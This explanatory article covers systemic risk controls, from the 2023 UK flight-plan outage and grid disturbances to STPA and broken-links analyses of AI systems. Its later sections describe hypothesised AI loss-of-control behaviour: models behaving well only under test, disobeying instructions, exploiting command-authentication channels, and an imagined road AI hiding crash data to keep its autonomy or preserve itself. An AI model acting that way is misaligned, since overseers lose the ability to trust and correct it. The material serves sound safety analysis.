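# Systemic risk controls for complex technologies with interacting hazards

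## Interacting hazards and the kinds of control used against them

Systemic risk controls are measures that prevent or limit harm in technologies whose worst failures come from the way their parts interact. Power grids, air traffic control and nuclear plants are classic examples, and governments and researchers now apply the same ideas to large AI systems. Engineers can make a single component more reliable by testing it, strengthening it or adding a spare. These methods help less when each component works and the harm comes from interactions between components, or between the equipment and the people, companies and rules around it. Much of the vocabulary for this problem dates from accident research of the 1980s and 1990s.

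### An outage in British airspace

On 28 August 2023, the software that processes flight plans for British airspace received a plan it could not process, and within about 20 seconds both the main system and its backup had shut down. An outside panel reconstructed the sequence for the UK's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, in the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

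An airline filed a Los Angeles to Paris flight plan that fully complied with the international format. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, converted the file and added waypoints, as it does routinely. The British software then searched the converted plan for the points where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point and correctly rejected two candidate exit points because they appeared only among Eurocontrol's additions, not in the airline's own plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, code DVL. The airline's plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software matched the two, which put the aircraft's exit from UK airspace well before its entry. It then disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep corrupt data from reaching air traffic controllers. The backup ran the same search on the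 same plan and also disconnected itself.

Staff switched to entering flight plans by hand, at roughly 60 an hour compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. Air traffic managers cut departures to match. The panel found no reports of safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure, but the failure disrupted more than 700,000 people's journeys, and the panel estimated the likely cost at £75 million to £100 million.

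The software was flawed because it could not distinguish between two places with the same code. But over 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, and the same flight had operated before without trouble. NATS, the company that runs the system, concluded that four conditions had to coincide for the failure to occur, including the same code appearing on each side of British airspace and an exit point missing from the airline's plan. Someone checking the airline's plan, Eurocontrol's additions or the shutdown rule separately would have found little to correct.

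A *sociotechnical system* consists of people, machines, organisations and rules that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone. In this case, the size of the disruption depended on the software, the seven terminals for manual entry at the main control centre, and the lack of staff trained to enter complete plans at the other centre. A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. Examples include controllers working from false flight data and more aircraft in the sky than controllers can handle. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A *control* is any technical, organisational or regulatory measure that prevents a hazard or limits its harm.

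The automatic shutdown was a control that worked against false data. It also removed over 90 per cent of the system's capacity, so air traffic managers needed a second control, a limit on departures, to keep traffic within what controllers could manage. Passengers bore the consequences of that limit. Designers of a control have to consider how its activation will change the system around it and what will follow.

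### Complexity and coupling

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such events in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which he built around the near disaster at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He sorted systems along two dimensions.

PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes *interactive complexity* as high when no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of a given action. In a linear system, by contrast, one step leads to the next in an order that staff expect. A connection is *tightly coupled* if it passes a disturbance on before anyone can intervene. In loosely coupled systems, people have time to pause, substitute or wait. Many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but PSNet counts only hospitals as tightly coupled too.

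Four systems show how the dimensions separate:

- A dam is linear and tightly coupled. If it breaks, the water leaves at once and nobody can call it back, but the path of the damage is easy to foresee.
- An assembly line is linear and fairly loosely coupled. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry, used it as his example of a linear system, in which a failure halfway along does not interact unexpectedly with other failures. Supervisors can also stop the line.
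- A power grid is tightly coupled, because supply and demand have to match from second to second. Perrow's chart has it as more complex than a dam and less complex than a nuclear plant.
- A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Heat, pressure, valves and instruments affect one another in ways that operators cannot always see, and the reactor does not wait while they work it out.

In *Normal Accidents*, published in The Montreal Review, Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone is trying hard to be safe, but complexity makes two or more failures interact unexpectedly and tight coupling turns that interaction into a cascade, a sequence in which each failure makes further failures more likely. He did not consider the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima normal accidents, and he thought people could have prevented them. His belief that accidents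 fitting the definition are inevitable has long been disputed.

The chart is based on judgement and has no units, so it cannot show that one grid is twice as complex as another, but it helps in choosing controls. Designers can foresee less in a complex system, so controls that work whatever the cause of a failure are more useful there. Tight coupling leaves less time to respond, which favours automatic controls and spare capacity over human intervention. Connecting new things to a system can also change its position on the chart.

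### From government to the work itself

Perrow's dimensions describe the system in which an accident happens, but not who set it up that way. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher whose early work on control systems for hazardous plants drew him into psychology, management and law, took up that question. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) arranges everyone who affects safety in a hierarchy. At the top, government passes laws. Regulators and industry associations turn the laws into rules, companies turn the rules into policy, managers turn policy into plans, and staff act on the plans. At the bottom is the hazardous process itself, such as a reactor or a ship at sea.

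Instructions pass from higher levels to lower ones, and information is supposed to return through work logs, operations reviews, incident reports, accident analyses and, finally, public opinion. Each level also faces outside pressures, such as markets for companies and changing political moods for governments. The levels change at different speeds. Rasmussen observed that technology changes faster than management, and that law changes more slowly than both.

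Rasmussen's main example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open on 6 March 1987 and capsized, killing 193 people. His diagram of the accident traces the causes well beyond the crew. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Operations managers pushed to save time and transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where docking required a different procedure. Rasmussen argued that all of them were trying to save money within their own area and that none could see the state of the whole system. Under those conditions, a single act by one person was enough to trigger the accident.

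Rasmussen pointed out that people hardly ever follow work rules to the letter, because rule writers cannot foresee local conditions. After any accident, investigators can therefore easily find somebody near the end of the chain of events who broke a rule. That person may have made a real mistake, but correcting it may still leave all the other contributing factors in place.

### What makes a hazard diffuse

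One can call the ferry's overloading and hurried schedule, taken together, a *diffuse hazard*, meaning a hazard with many contributors, no single trigger and no single owner. A recent near miss on the American grid shows each of these features more clearly, partly because the people involved logged it to the second.

At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled free on a transmission line in northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment isolated the line within two or three cycles of the alternating current, about a twentieth of a second, according to preliminary findings that Dominion, the local utility, published with Wharton (2026) in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*. This was normal, but data centres in the area sensed the disturbance and switched to their own backup power, which removed 2,970 megawatts of demand from the grid. With less power flowing, the voltage rose,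 and 67 seconds after the first loss the high voltage caused a further 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. PJM, the regional grid operator, put the total at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such event it had seen.

No blackout followed. Equipment and operators brought the voltage down, and PJM corrected the imbalance between supply and demand within nine minutes, well under the 30 the standard allows. But the event was more than twice the size of similar ones in July 2024 and February 2025, which were about 1,500 megawatts each.

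NERC's *Incident Review*, a study of the July 2024 event by the body that writes North American grid reliability standards, traced the behaviour of data centres to equipment from many vendors and to settings that owners choose for themselves. One common scheme counts voltage disturbances and moves the whole site to backup power, typically after three within a minute. The grid's own scheme uses switches that automatically reconnect a line several times after a fault, in case the fault has cleared. In 2024 the reconnections produced six disturbances in 82 seconds, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected at the third. Both schemes are sensible protections, and NERC attributed most of the loss to the interaction between them. There is less evidence about the 2026 event. Wharton called the data centres' sensitivity to voltage the likely cause, but the joint review was still running.

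The trigger in 2024 was a failed lightning arrestor, and in 2026 it was apparently a joint overheated by badly tightened bolts. Almost any ordinary fault in the right place would have the same effect, so repairing the joint removes very little of the hazard.

The utility owned the line, the data-centre companies owned the settings and PJM had to rebalance supply and demand afterwards. PJM noted that NERC's reliability standards did not apply to data centres at the time of the event. FERC, the federal energy regulator, had begun to close that gap only six days earlier with its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), which gave NERC until 31 December 2026 to file a first set of mandatory standards. That set will not include a requirement for how large a disturbance a data centre must tolerate before it disconnects, which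 NERC expects to add in 2027.

Diffuse hazards can also cause serious failures, such as the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal. In a report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected.

### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

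In finance, systemic risk is the danger that trouble at one institution spreads to others, a process called contagion, until the financial system stops serving the wider economy. For example, a bank may fail for ordinary reasons and be unable to repay its lenders. The lenders then sell assets to raise cash, which lowers prices and weakens other banks that hold the same assets.

Safety researchers use "systemic risk" for risk that emerges from a sociotechnical system. Such risk can arise without any initial failure, for example when two sound protection schemes interact, or when cautious software processes a valid flight plan. The two uses of the term overlap, since both concern risk that arises from, or spreads through, the connections in a system. Rasmussen used an example from finance when he warned about coupling, citing the part that computerised trading played in the Wall Street turbulence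 of 1987.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines "systemic risk" much more narrowly. Article 3(65) confines it to risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". These models can perform many kinds of task, and developers can build them into many products. Their capabilities are "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build on the model and those that use their products.

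The Virginia event would fall outside this definition, even though data centres train and run AI models, because the danger came from power-supply settings rather than from what any model could do. An accident between two modest AI systems that work well separately would also fall outside it. The legal term identifies a class of models whose developers have extra duties. Treating it as a general theory of how AI could cause systemic harm would leave out much of the subject.

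### Controls by type and stage

Technical controls act through equipment and software, organisational controls through the way people and companies work, and regulatory controls through rules that an outside authority sets or enforces. Each kind can be introduced during a technology's design, deployment or operation.

| | Design | Deployment | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | Flight-plan software that shuts down on implausible data | New filters for the UK flight-plan system, which engineers checked for safety | Capacitor banks that disconnect automatically when grid voltage rises too far |
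| **Organisational** | Studies of how much demand a line fault could remove, as NERC recommends | Agreements on how fast a data centre may add load when it connects, also on NERC's list | Departure slots that hold air traffic to what controllers can handle |
| **Regulatory** | International standards for naming waypoints | A rule that data centres stay connected through ordinary faults, which PJM has proposed | The standard that gives grid operators 30 minutes to correct an imbalance |

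Some of these controls are weaker than a table suggests. The naming standards for waypoints reduce confusion, but thousands of duplicate codes remain. Other controls have not yet been put into practice. PJM (2026) announced the rule for data centres in September, seven weeks after the Virginia event, and filed its provisions with the federal regulator on 16 November, as The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reported.

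The timing of a control affects how hard it is to apply and whom it binds. David Souder, who directs system operations at PJM, said of the data-centre rule that "you really need these requirements in place before the load comes on the system". For sites already running, PJM has to negotiate a transition plan and ask owners to change settings they chose in order to protect their own equipment. Grid operators had faced the same difficulty with wind and solar plants, whose electronics disconnected during minor disturbances. PJM responded in 2019 with voluntary guidelines.

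## Deriving controls from a model of responsibilities and feedback

To have a requirement in place before new equipment connects, as PJM wanted for data centres, engineers have to find dangerous interactions before they cause accidents. Since the 1940s they have mostly looked for these interactions by asking how each component could fail. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that systems built around software and people need a different starting point. In her account, safety depends on enforcing constraints on how the whole system behaves, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Accidents happen when a constraint is missing or poorly enforced, and a broken part is only one possible reason for that.

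Leveson published this account in the early 2000s as the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). She and her colleague John Thomas then developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which derives safety requirements from a diagram of who or what controls each process.

### Broken parts and missing constraints

In failure modes and effects analysis, one of the older methods, engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects on the rest of the system. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. If they know how often each failure occurs, they can calculate how often to expect the accident. Suppose a spacecraft's computer shuts down the landing engines only when three sensors all signal touchdown, and each sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of signalling falsely. The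 chance of three false signals at once is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion, as long as the sensors fail independently.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a standard example of what such a calculation can miss. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the likely sequence. When the landing legs unfolded, the vibration set off the touchdown sensors. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and software both met their specifications, but nobody had written a requirement to ignore signals from the unfolding legs. According to *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), the safety assessment relied on failure-based methods, which look for broken parts, and overlooked the missing requirement.

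Leveson and Thomas accept that the older methods suit much electromechanical equipment. Engineers can measure how fast a bearing wears out, and it behaves on a test bench much as it does in the machine. Software does not wear out, but a design error makes it do the wrong thing every time the triggering conditions occur, so a failure rate means little. People adjust to the machines and colleagues around them, so studying them separately and adding up the results is misleading.

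### Losses and hazards in a control room

STPA has four steps, and one hypothetical example can illustrate all of them. A grid company installs an AI system that recommends switching actions, such as opening or closing the circuit breakers at the ends of a transmission line. An operator in the control room accepts or rejects each recommendation. One evening, line A is out of service while a crew repairs it. Line B carries the extra power, line C is available as a backup, and demand is rising. All timings in the example are invented.

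Analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that people with a stake in the system want to avoid. Here the losses are injuries, power cuts and damaged equipment. The analysts then name the hazards for the grid as a whole:

- H1: A line carries more power than it can safely bear.
- H2: A line is live while someone is working on it.

Neither hazard statement includes a cause, such as a broken part or a person's mistake. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming causes this early because analysts who do so tend to overlook the less obvious ones. Analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out: no line may carry more than its limit, and no line may be live during repairs. They also write constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. If line B exceeds its limit, the control room must detect the overload and reduce it before the line overheats and disconnects.

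### The control structure

The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what directs each process, through which actions and with what feedback. Authority runs from top to bottom. The regulator sets rules for the grid company, managers set procedures for the operator, and the operator sends commands to the breakers. As feedback, the operator receives measurements and breaker positions, the managers receive shift logs, and the regulator receives incident reports. The diagram resembles Rasmussen's hierarchy, but STPA analysts label every instruction and signal because they will examine the instructions one by one.

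Each controller, human or machine, needs a way of choosing actions and a picture of the process it controls, which Leveson and Thomas call the control algorithm and the process model. For the operator, these are training and a mental picture of the grid, and for the AI system, they are its trained model and the data it receives. An arrow in the diagram means only that somebody can send an instruction, which the recipient may not obey.

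Drawing the diagram can immediately expose a flaw. In the example, a maintenance coordinator uses a work-permit system to record which lines have crews on them. If no arrow runs from that system to the AI system, the AI system will recommend reconnections without information on where crews are working, and a reconnection could kill a crew member.

The AI system's position is harder to settle. On paper, it only advises the operator. But if managers demand a written reason each time an operator rejects a recommendation, operators may come to accept nearly all recommendations, and the AI system would then direct the grid in practice. Analysts therefore need to know how the control room works on a busy evening as well as its written procedures.

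### Four kinds of unsafe control action

In the third step, analysts check the instructions in the diagram for *unsafe control actions*, which are instructions that create a hazard because they are missing, wrong, mistimed or applied for the wrong duration. They turn each one into a requirement. The table shows the results for the AI system's recommendations and lists each requirement's owner, the person or company responsible for ensuring it is met.

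| Type | Unsafe control action | Requirement | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The AI system recommends nothing while line B is over its limit (H1) | If no recommendation appears within 60 seconds, the operator starts the manual switching plan | Shift supervisor |
| Wrong | The AI system recommends reconnecting line A while the crew is working on it (H2) | Breakers on a line with an open work permit reject any command to close | Grid company's control-systems engineer |
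| Mistimed | The AI system recommends switching to line C, but too late to relieve line B (H1) | The recommendation reaches the operator within 60 seconds of the overload | AI supplier |
| Wrong duration | The AI system stops recommending line C before line B has cooled (H1) | The recommendation stays in force until line B has been below its temperature limit for ten minutes | Grid company's network engineer |

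The context makes each action unsafe. Reconnecting line A is routine when nobody is working on it, so a rule against reconnecting lines would be useless. Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts state the true condition ("while the crew is working on it") and leave the controller's mistaken belief about it for the fourth step. Duration matters only for actions that continue over time, such as a recommendation to keep line C in use, and not for a command to open a breaker.

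The second row is needed even if the operator would be expected to notice the crew's permit and reject the recommendation. STPA analysts assume the worst conditions throughout, so they include an action even when a safeguard against it exists, since the safeguard may not work when needed.

### Why an unsafe action would happen

The fourth step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe action could come about, or how a safe one could still end in a hazard. For example, the AI system might recommend reconnecting line A because the crew started work before the coordinator entered the permit, or because the permit system sends its data only once an hour. The AI system might also receive a correct permit but give it no weight, because its developers trained it on years of records in which permits appeared only as free text.

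Now suppose the AI system correctly recommends line C and the operator accepts, but the breaker sticks. If the control-room screen shows "command sent" instead of the breaker's actual position, the operator will believe that line B is safe. The screen must therefore show the breaker's actual position, a requirement that no one would find by studying the AI system alone.

Some users of STPA told Thomas that this step felt ad hoc compared with the orderly search for unsafe actions. He responded with a stricter version that sorts scenarios into four classes. In the first, the controller receives correct information and still acts unsafely. In the second, the information is wrong or missing. In the third, a safe command goes wrong on its way to the process, and in the fourth, it goes wrong within the process. Analysts write a broad scenario in each class and look for a remedy before they add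 detail.

For the lander, the first class produces a scenario in which the computer cuts the engines in the air although the sensors correctly show no landing. Thomas points out that the remedy then looks obvious: the software must not cut the engines without a current landing signal. The real software lacked that requirement.

### Whether there is time to respond

The 60-second limits in the table come from a condition that applies to any control that acts after a hazard has appeared. Suppose line B goes over its limit at time zero and will disconnect after a time *H* unless someone relieves it. The control room needs a time *D* to detect the overload. It then needs a time *C* to choose a response, and a time *A* for that response to take effect. Since each stage waits for the one before, relief arrives at *D* + *C* + *A*, and it prevents the harm only if

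*D* + *C* + *A* < *H*

Because STPA is a worst-case method, engineers should use the longest plausible times on the left and the shortest plausible time on the right, rather than averages, which would hide the worst evenings.

Suppose line B can bear its overload for 600 seconds. The measurements take 10 seconds to arrive, and the AI system takes 20 seconds to produce a recommendation. The operator usually needs 120 seconds to check it, but may need up to 420 when other alarms are sounding. Switching to line C takes another 90 seconds. The total is usually 240 seconds and at most 540, which leaves 60 seconds to spare.

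The same figures give the AI supplier's deadline. With 420 seconds for the operator and 90 for the switching, a recommendation has to appear within 90 seconds of the overload. The company keeps 30 of those seconds in reserve and sets a 60-second deadline in the contract. Cutting the AI system's time from 20 seconds to 2 would save only 18 seconds out of 540. The operator's check takes most of the time, and managers who shorten it weaken the safeguard it provides.

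If the overload is heavier and line B can bear it for only 120 seconds, the measurements, the recommendation and the switching take up all of that time and leave none for the operator. More training cannot fix this. The company can automate the response, or it can keep the normal load on line B low enough that losing another line never produces such an overload. The second option costs money every day, because the line then carries less power than it could. The Virginia disturbance of July 2026 left even less time, just over a minute.

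A further difficulty arises when the controlled process is itself an AI system. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that a human controller much slower than the AI has to predict its behaviour because there is no time to react. People may be poor at predicting a complex system. In terms of the condition, they have to intervene before time zero, based on a forecast.

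### Adapting STPA to AI systems

Leveson and Thomas wrote their handbook mainly with aircraft, power plants and similar systems in mind. To see what would have to change for AI, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied it to three systems and wrote a guideline called PHASE, for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems:

- A Dutch early-warning tool uses linear regression to predict a dangerous infection, late-onset sepsis, in premature babies. The analysis relied on a meeting with the developers and a published paper.
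- A Canadian project uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, to set insulin doses. The lead author met two researchers every month for eight months.
- Artists use text-to-image models to make storyboards for videos. The lead author interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants, who included artists and experts in developing the models.

The four steps carried over, and the search for unsafe control actions needed the least change. In the first step, which needed more change, Rismani and colleagues listed losses of privacy, creativity and diversity alongside deaths and injuries. They also restricted the analysis to how a model is built and used, because developers can choose its data and tests but have limited control over what it learns. In the second step, they let a component change roles. For example, a sepsis alert system gives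 advice if the physician may ignore its alerts, but it becomes a controller if the hospital requires the physician to act on them. The same problem arises in the hypothetical control room.

The fourth step gained scenarios in which an AI system changes through retraining, an update or a new use, and its safeguards are no longer adequate. Engineers seldom needed such scenarios for equipment with fixed abilities. In the grid example, the AI supplier might retrain its model on data from a network that has added several large data centres since the company's analysis. That analysis would then be out of date, and someone would have to be responsible for redoing it.

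The text-to-image case produced the most detailed results. Rismani and colleagues found 22 unsafe control actions in preparing training data and 16 in integrating the model into a product. Many concerned coordination. For example, the ethics and safety team might set filtering requirements late because it had too many reviews to do, and the product team would then go ahead with old filters. Testing the finished model might reveal a harmful image without revealing the overloaded review queue.

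They say the approach lets analysts find hazards that arise between components, take social causes into account, trace a harm to someone able to prevent it, and revisit the analysis as the system changes. The sepsis tool illustrates the first and third of these benefits. An audit might find the model's accuracy acceptable, yet a baby could still be harmed if a clinician trusted a wrong alert. An investigator can use the control structure to ask whether the problem began in the data, the model or the clinician's understanding of it.

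The evidence for these benefits is modest. The lead author performed the analyses, the co-authors reviewed them, and the same team then judged the method's benefits. They checked the hazards against published research and with experts, but did not follow the three products to see whether anyone adopted the resulting requirements or whether doing so reduced harm. The study shows that a trained analyst can apply STPA to quite different kinds of AI and get usable results. Each part of the text-to-image case took 10 to 12 hours.

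### Factors in loss of control

Researchers who worry about advanced AI often speak of "loss of control", by which they may mean a sudden escape from a laboratory or a slow slide into dependence. Barrett and colleagues used STAMP to sort these concerns. In its terms, someone has lost control when a system no longer operates within its safety constraints. They took a simple arrangement, in which people control a system that contains AI, and asked of each part of the loop how it could give way:

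- **The controller's rules.** Regulators or companies may set no constraint, set one that the technology outgrows, or relax a good one after a quiet period that owed something to luck. The people in charge may also see that a shutdown is necessary and refuse to order it, because their organisation depends on the AI.
- **The controller's understanding.** People may misjudge the AI's goals or abilities. Tests can miss a difference between the goal that developers intended and the one the model learned, and a model that detects the test may behave well only for its duration.
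- **The AI's response.** The AI may not carry out an instruction that conflicts with its goals. It may also refuse an instruction that would in fact create a hazard, which makes refusal hard to interpret.
- **The channels between them.** Commands or feedback may be late, missing or false, and an AI might even exploit the mechanism that checks who is giving the commands.

Dependency is the factor most relevant to the control room. After several years with the AI system, the company may have few operators left who can plan a switching sequence by hand. The off switch would still work, but a manager would hesitate to use it on a night of heavy demand. Requiring operators to practise manual switching every month, with the shift supervisor responsible for the requirement, would protect the company's ability to turn the AI system off, although it would not change the AI itself.

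Barrett and colleagues drew these factors from published arguments about AI and from the structure of the control loop. They tried the list on one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency that uses AI to search chat messages for bomb threats. The list is therefore a set of prompts for analysts and does not indicate how often any factor occurs. It does not yet cover systems with several interacting AI agents or systems in which AI assists a human controller, both of which they left for later work. The hypothetical control room is of the second kind, so analysts there would have to extend the list themselves.

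It is an open question whether anyone could build an effective control structure around an AI far more capable than people. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the modelling would still be worthwhile, because it could convince designers that they should not build the system at all.

### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the scenarios that fault trees and similar methods found, and many more that involved software or no failure. They say it also took less time and money. In some trials, they report, the organisers chose a system that had already had an accident, without telling the analysts about the accident, and only STPA found the cause.

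The inventors of a method are not neutral judges of it, and counting scenarios favours whichever method lists the most. Trials that test whether analysts can identify a past accident they haven't been told about are more convincing, because their findings can be checked against what happened. However, the organisers of an STPA trial may well have chosen an accident that involved interactions, which STPA is designed to find.

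Before writing their guideline, Rismani and colleagues compared STPA with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) on text-to-image models. They concluded that STPA gave analysts a more structured way to look for sources of harm. It also brought in hazards from the model's surroundings, such as how a company organises development or builds the model into a product. This difference is expected because FMEA begins with components, while STPA begins with a diagram of the people and machines that control them. The result supports using STPA where the concern is coordination, but it does not show that FMEA is worse at finding a faulty component.

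Barrett and colleagues also cite work by Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI coding agent in 2025 and found that the method could identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Unstructured analysis is a weaker baseline than a well-made fault tree, but it may be the more relevant one for companies that now rely on brainstorming.

### What the method leaves to judgement

Two competent teams can analyse the same control room and reach different results. One might model the AI system as an adviser, while the other, after talking to the night shift, models it as the controller. Leveson and Thomas argue that such differences usually matter little, because a problem missed among the control actions tends to reappear as a feedback problem. Rismani and colleagues are less confident. They warn that an analyst can leave out the social parts of a system, and they recommend that several people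 with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists, though they did not measure how much such lists differ. Thomas reports that his stricter procedure makes results more repeatable but requires more rules and a longer training course.

A diagram of control and feedback describes the relation between a dispatcher and a breaker well, but it describes colleagues making a decision together poorly. Analysts who care most about such collaborative relations can instead use methods such as broken-links, which examines what happens when information does not pass between two parties, and functional resonance analysis, which examines how ordinary variations in work combine.

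The list of scenarios can also become long. The PHASE guideline suggests two to five scenarios for each unsafe action, so the 22 unsafe actions in the preparation of image data would yield between 44 and 110 scenarios for one part of one product. The list may still be incomplete. Leveson and Thomas say that their categories of unsafe control action are provably complete, but that does not make the lists of causes within them complete, and several of their own lists end in "etc." Barrett and colleagues know of no method that can guarantee finding every hazard.

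Engineers can stop listing causes once a control covers all of them. A lock that prevents a breaker from closing on a line with an open permit works whether the AI system's bad recommendation came from old data, bad training or a careless operator. The engineers still have to analyse the new lock, because it works only if the coordinator enters every permit before work starts.

STPA also gives no probabilities. Analysts can rank scenarios by the severity of the loss, but a company that can afford only three of ten new controls would like to know which scenarios are likely. Defenders of STPA answer that the probabilities from older methods can be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

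Good data on one hazard is still useful when the estimate for another is bad. The grid company probably has decades of records on breakers that stick, so it can calculate how much a second breaker would reduce the danger. It has no such records for a newly trained AI system that might recommend reconnecting a line under repair, so it has to decide based on severity alone. Reconnecting the line could kill a crew member, which is enough to justify fitting the lock.

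## Forecasting risks in an AI-managed road system

*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) attempts a risk analysis of MILTON, an imagined AI that runs the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. The name is short for Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network. Analysts who apply STPA to a control room can visit it, read its procedures and talk to the night shift, but they cannot do this for a system that does not exist yet. The paper uses the broken-links method to examine what would happen each time a piece of information failed to arrive.

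MILTON is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the wide range of mental work people can do. Most writing on the dangers of AGI does not specify what the AI would do. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) searched three databases for an earlier review, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, and found only 16 journal articles that qualified. Eight were philosophical discussions, and just three described what the AI was for. The researchers gave MILTON a particular job because a road authority can do little with a general warning that an AI might escape human control.

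### The imagined system

The state government owns MILTON and sets it four goals: safer roads, smoother traffic, less environmental damage and lower costs. MILTON directs driverless vehicles, electronic signs, roadside equipment and surveillance systems. It uses apps, radio and social media to reach the many people who still drive themselves. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

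The researchers developed this scenario in three online workshops. Six of the eight authors then spent two days together drawing networks of how the system would function, and the other two reviewed the result. Nobody outside the team checked it. McLean and colleagues say that no experts on such a system exist because nobody is building one. That is true of MILTON as a whole, but police officers, insurers and traffic controllers appear in the model and could have said whether it describes their work sensibly.

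### Three networks

Broken-links analysis starts from an older method, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), which researchers have used to study air traffic control and submarine control rooms. EAST describes a system as three networks:

- The task network shows which jobs depend on or influence one another. MILTON's has five high-level tasks: operating the roads, monitoring the roads, operating the AI, managing the AI and managing public relations. They contain 37 smaller tasks. People monitor only the management of the AI.
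- The social network shows who communicates with whom. It has 33 actors, including MILTON, cyclists, insurers, police, cameras and phone apps.
- The information network contains 41 kinds of information, such as traffic status, crash and injury data, complaints and MILTON's own plans, and shows how they relate.

Analysts can measure how connected each network is by its density, the share of possible one-way links that exist. A network of *n* items has at most *n*(*n* − 1) such links, because each item can send something to *n* − 1 others. The five tasks have 15 of a possible 5 × 4 = 20 links, a density of 0.75, which McLean and colleagues take as a sign of tight coupling. But density doesn't measure how much time people have to intervene, which coupling in Perrow's sense depends on.

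The social network has 546 of a possible 1,056 links. McLean and colleagues write that they included only interactions between MILTON and other actors, but with 32 other actors there could be at most 64 such links. They probably mapped the wider network and broke only MILTON's links, though they do not explain the difference.

### Breaking one link

The team combined the networks into tables for the analysis. Each row lists a sender, a receiver and a kind of information that should pass between them. In one row, MILTON sends crash and injury data to the state government.

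When this link works, officials can search the data for patterns that call for a change in policy. The analyst now assumes that the data never arrives. If connected driverless cars began colliding with one another in a new way, officials would not notice the trend, road safety policy would stay the same, and the crashes would continue. The analyst records this outcome as a safety risk. One author worked through all the rows this way, a second checked them, and the others reviewed the results.

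The row does not give a reason for the missing data. The cause could be a network fault or a badly designed report. McLean and colleagues also raise the possibility that MILTON hides figures that reflect badly on it, to avoid losing some of its autonomy. The right control depends on the cause. A backup connection would deal with a network fault but not with deliberate concealment. To deal with concealment, the government would need crash records that do not pass through MILTON.

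The police are an obvious source of such records, although McLean and colleagues note that police reports often serve legal purposes and contain little about how to prevent a crash. Whether the police could supply them depends on the link between the police and the government. The analysis omits that link and every other interaction that does not involve MILTON, which is a serious omission in a study of systemic risk. A similar map of the July 2024 grid disturbance, with only PJM's own links, would not have shown the conflict between the switches on the line and the data centres' protection.

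The method also covers only information that fails to arrive. STPA analysts ask about wrong and late signals too, and a false report that a road is clear may be more dangerous than no report. Because the analyst breaks one link at a time, the tables do not show what might happen if two links failed together.

### What the 363 risks contain

The team found 141 risks in the links between tasks and 222 in the links between actors.

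| Category | Between tasks | Between actors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | not listed | 26 | 26 |
| MILTON leaves human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON preserves itself | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **All risks** | **141** | **222** | **363** |

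The category counts add up to more than 363 because one risk can belong to several categories. For example, if MILTON lacks data on the status of its connected vehicles, it cannot manage them safely or efficiently.

The table counts each risk once, regardless of how likely it is or how much harm it would do, so it is not a ranking. A public transport company that overspends because it lacks cost data counts as one risk, and so does an AI that escapes its controllers. The totals also depend on how finely the team divided its material. The 141 task risks come from 15 links, about nine per link. If the team had listed crashes and injuries as two kinds of information, the number of safety risks would have been higher even though the roads were no more dangerous.

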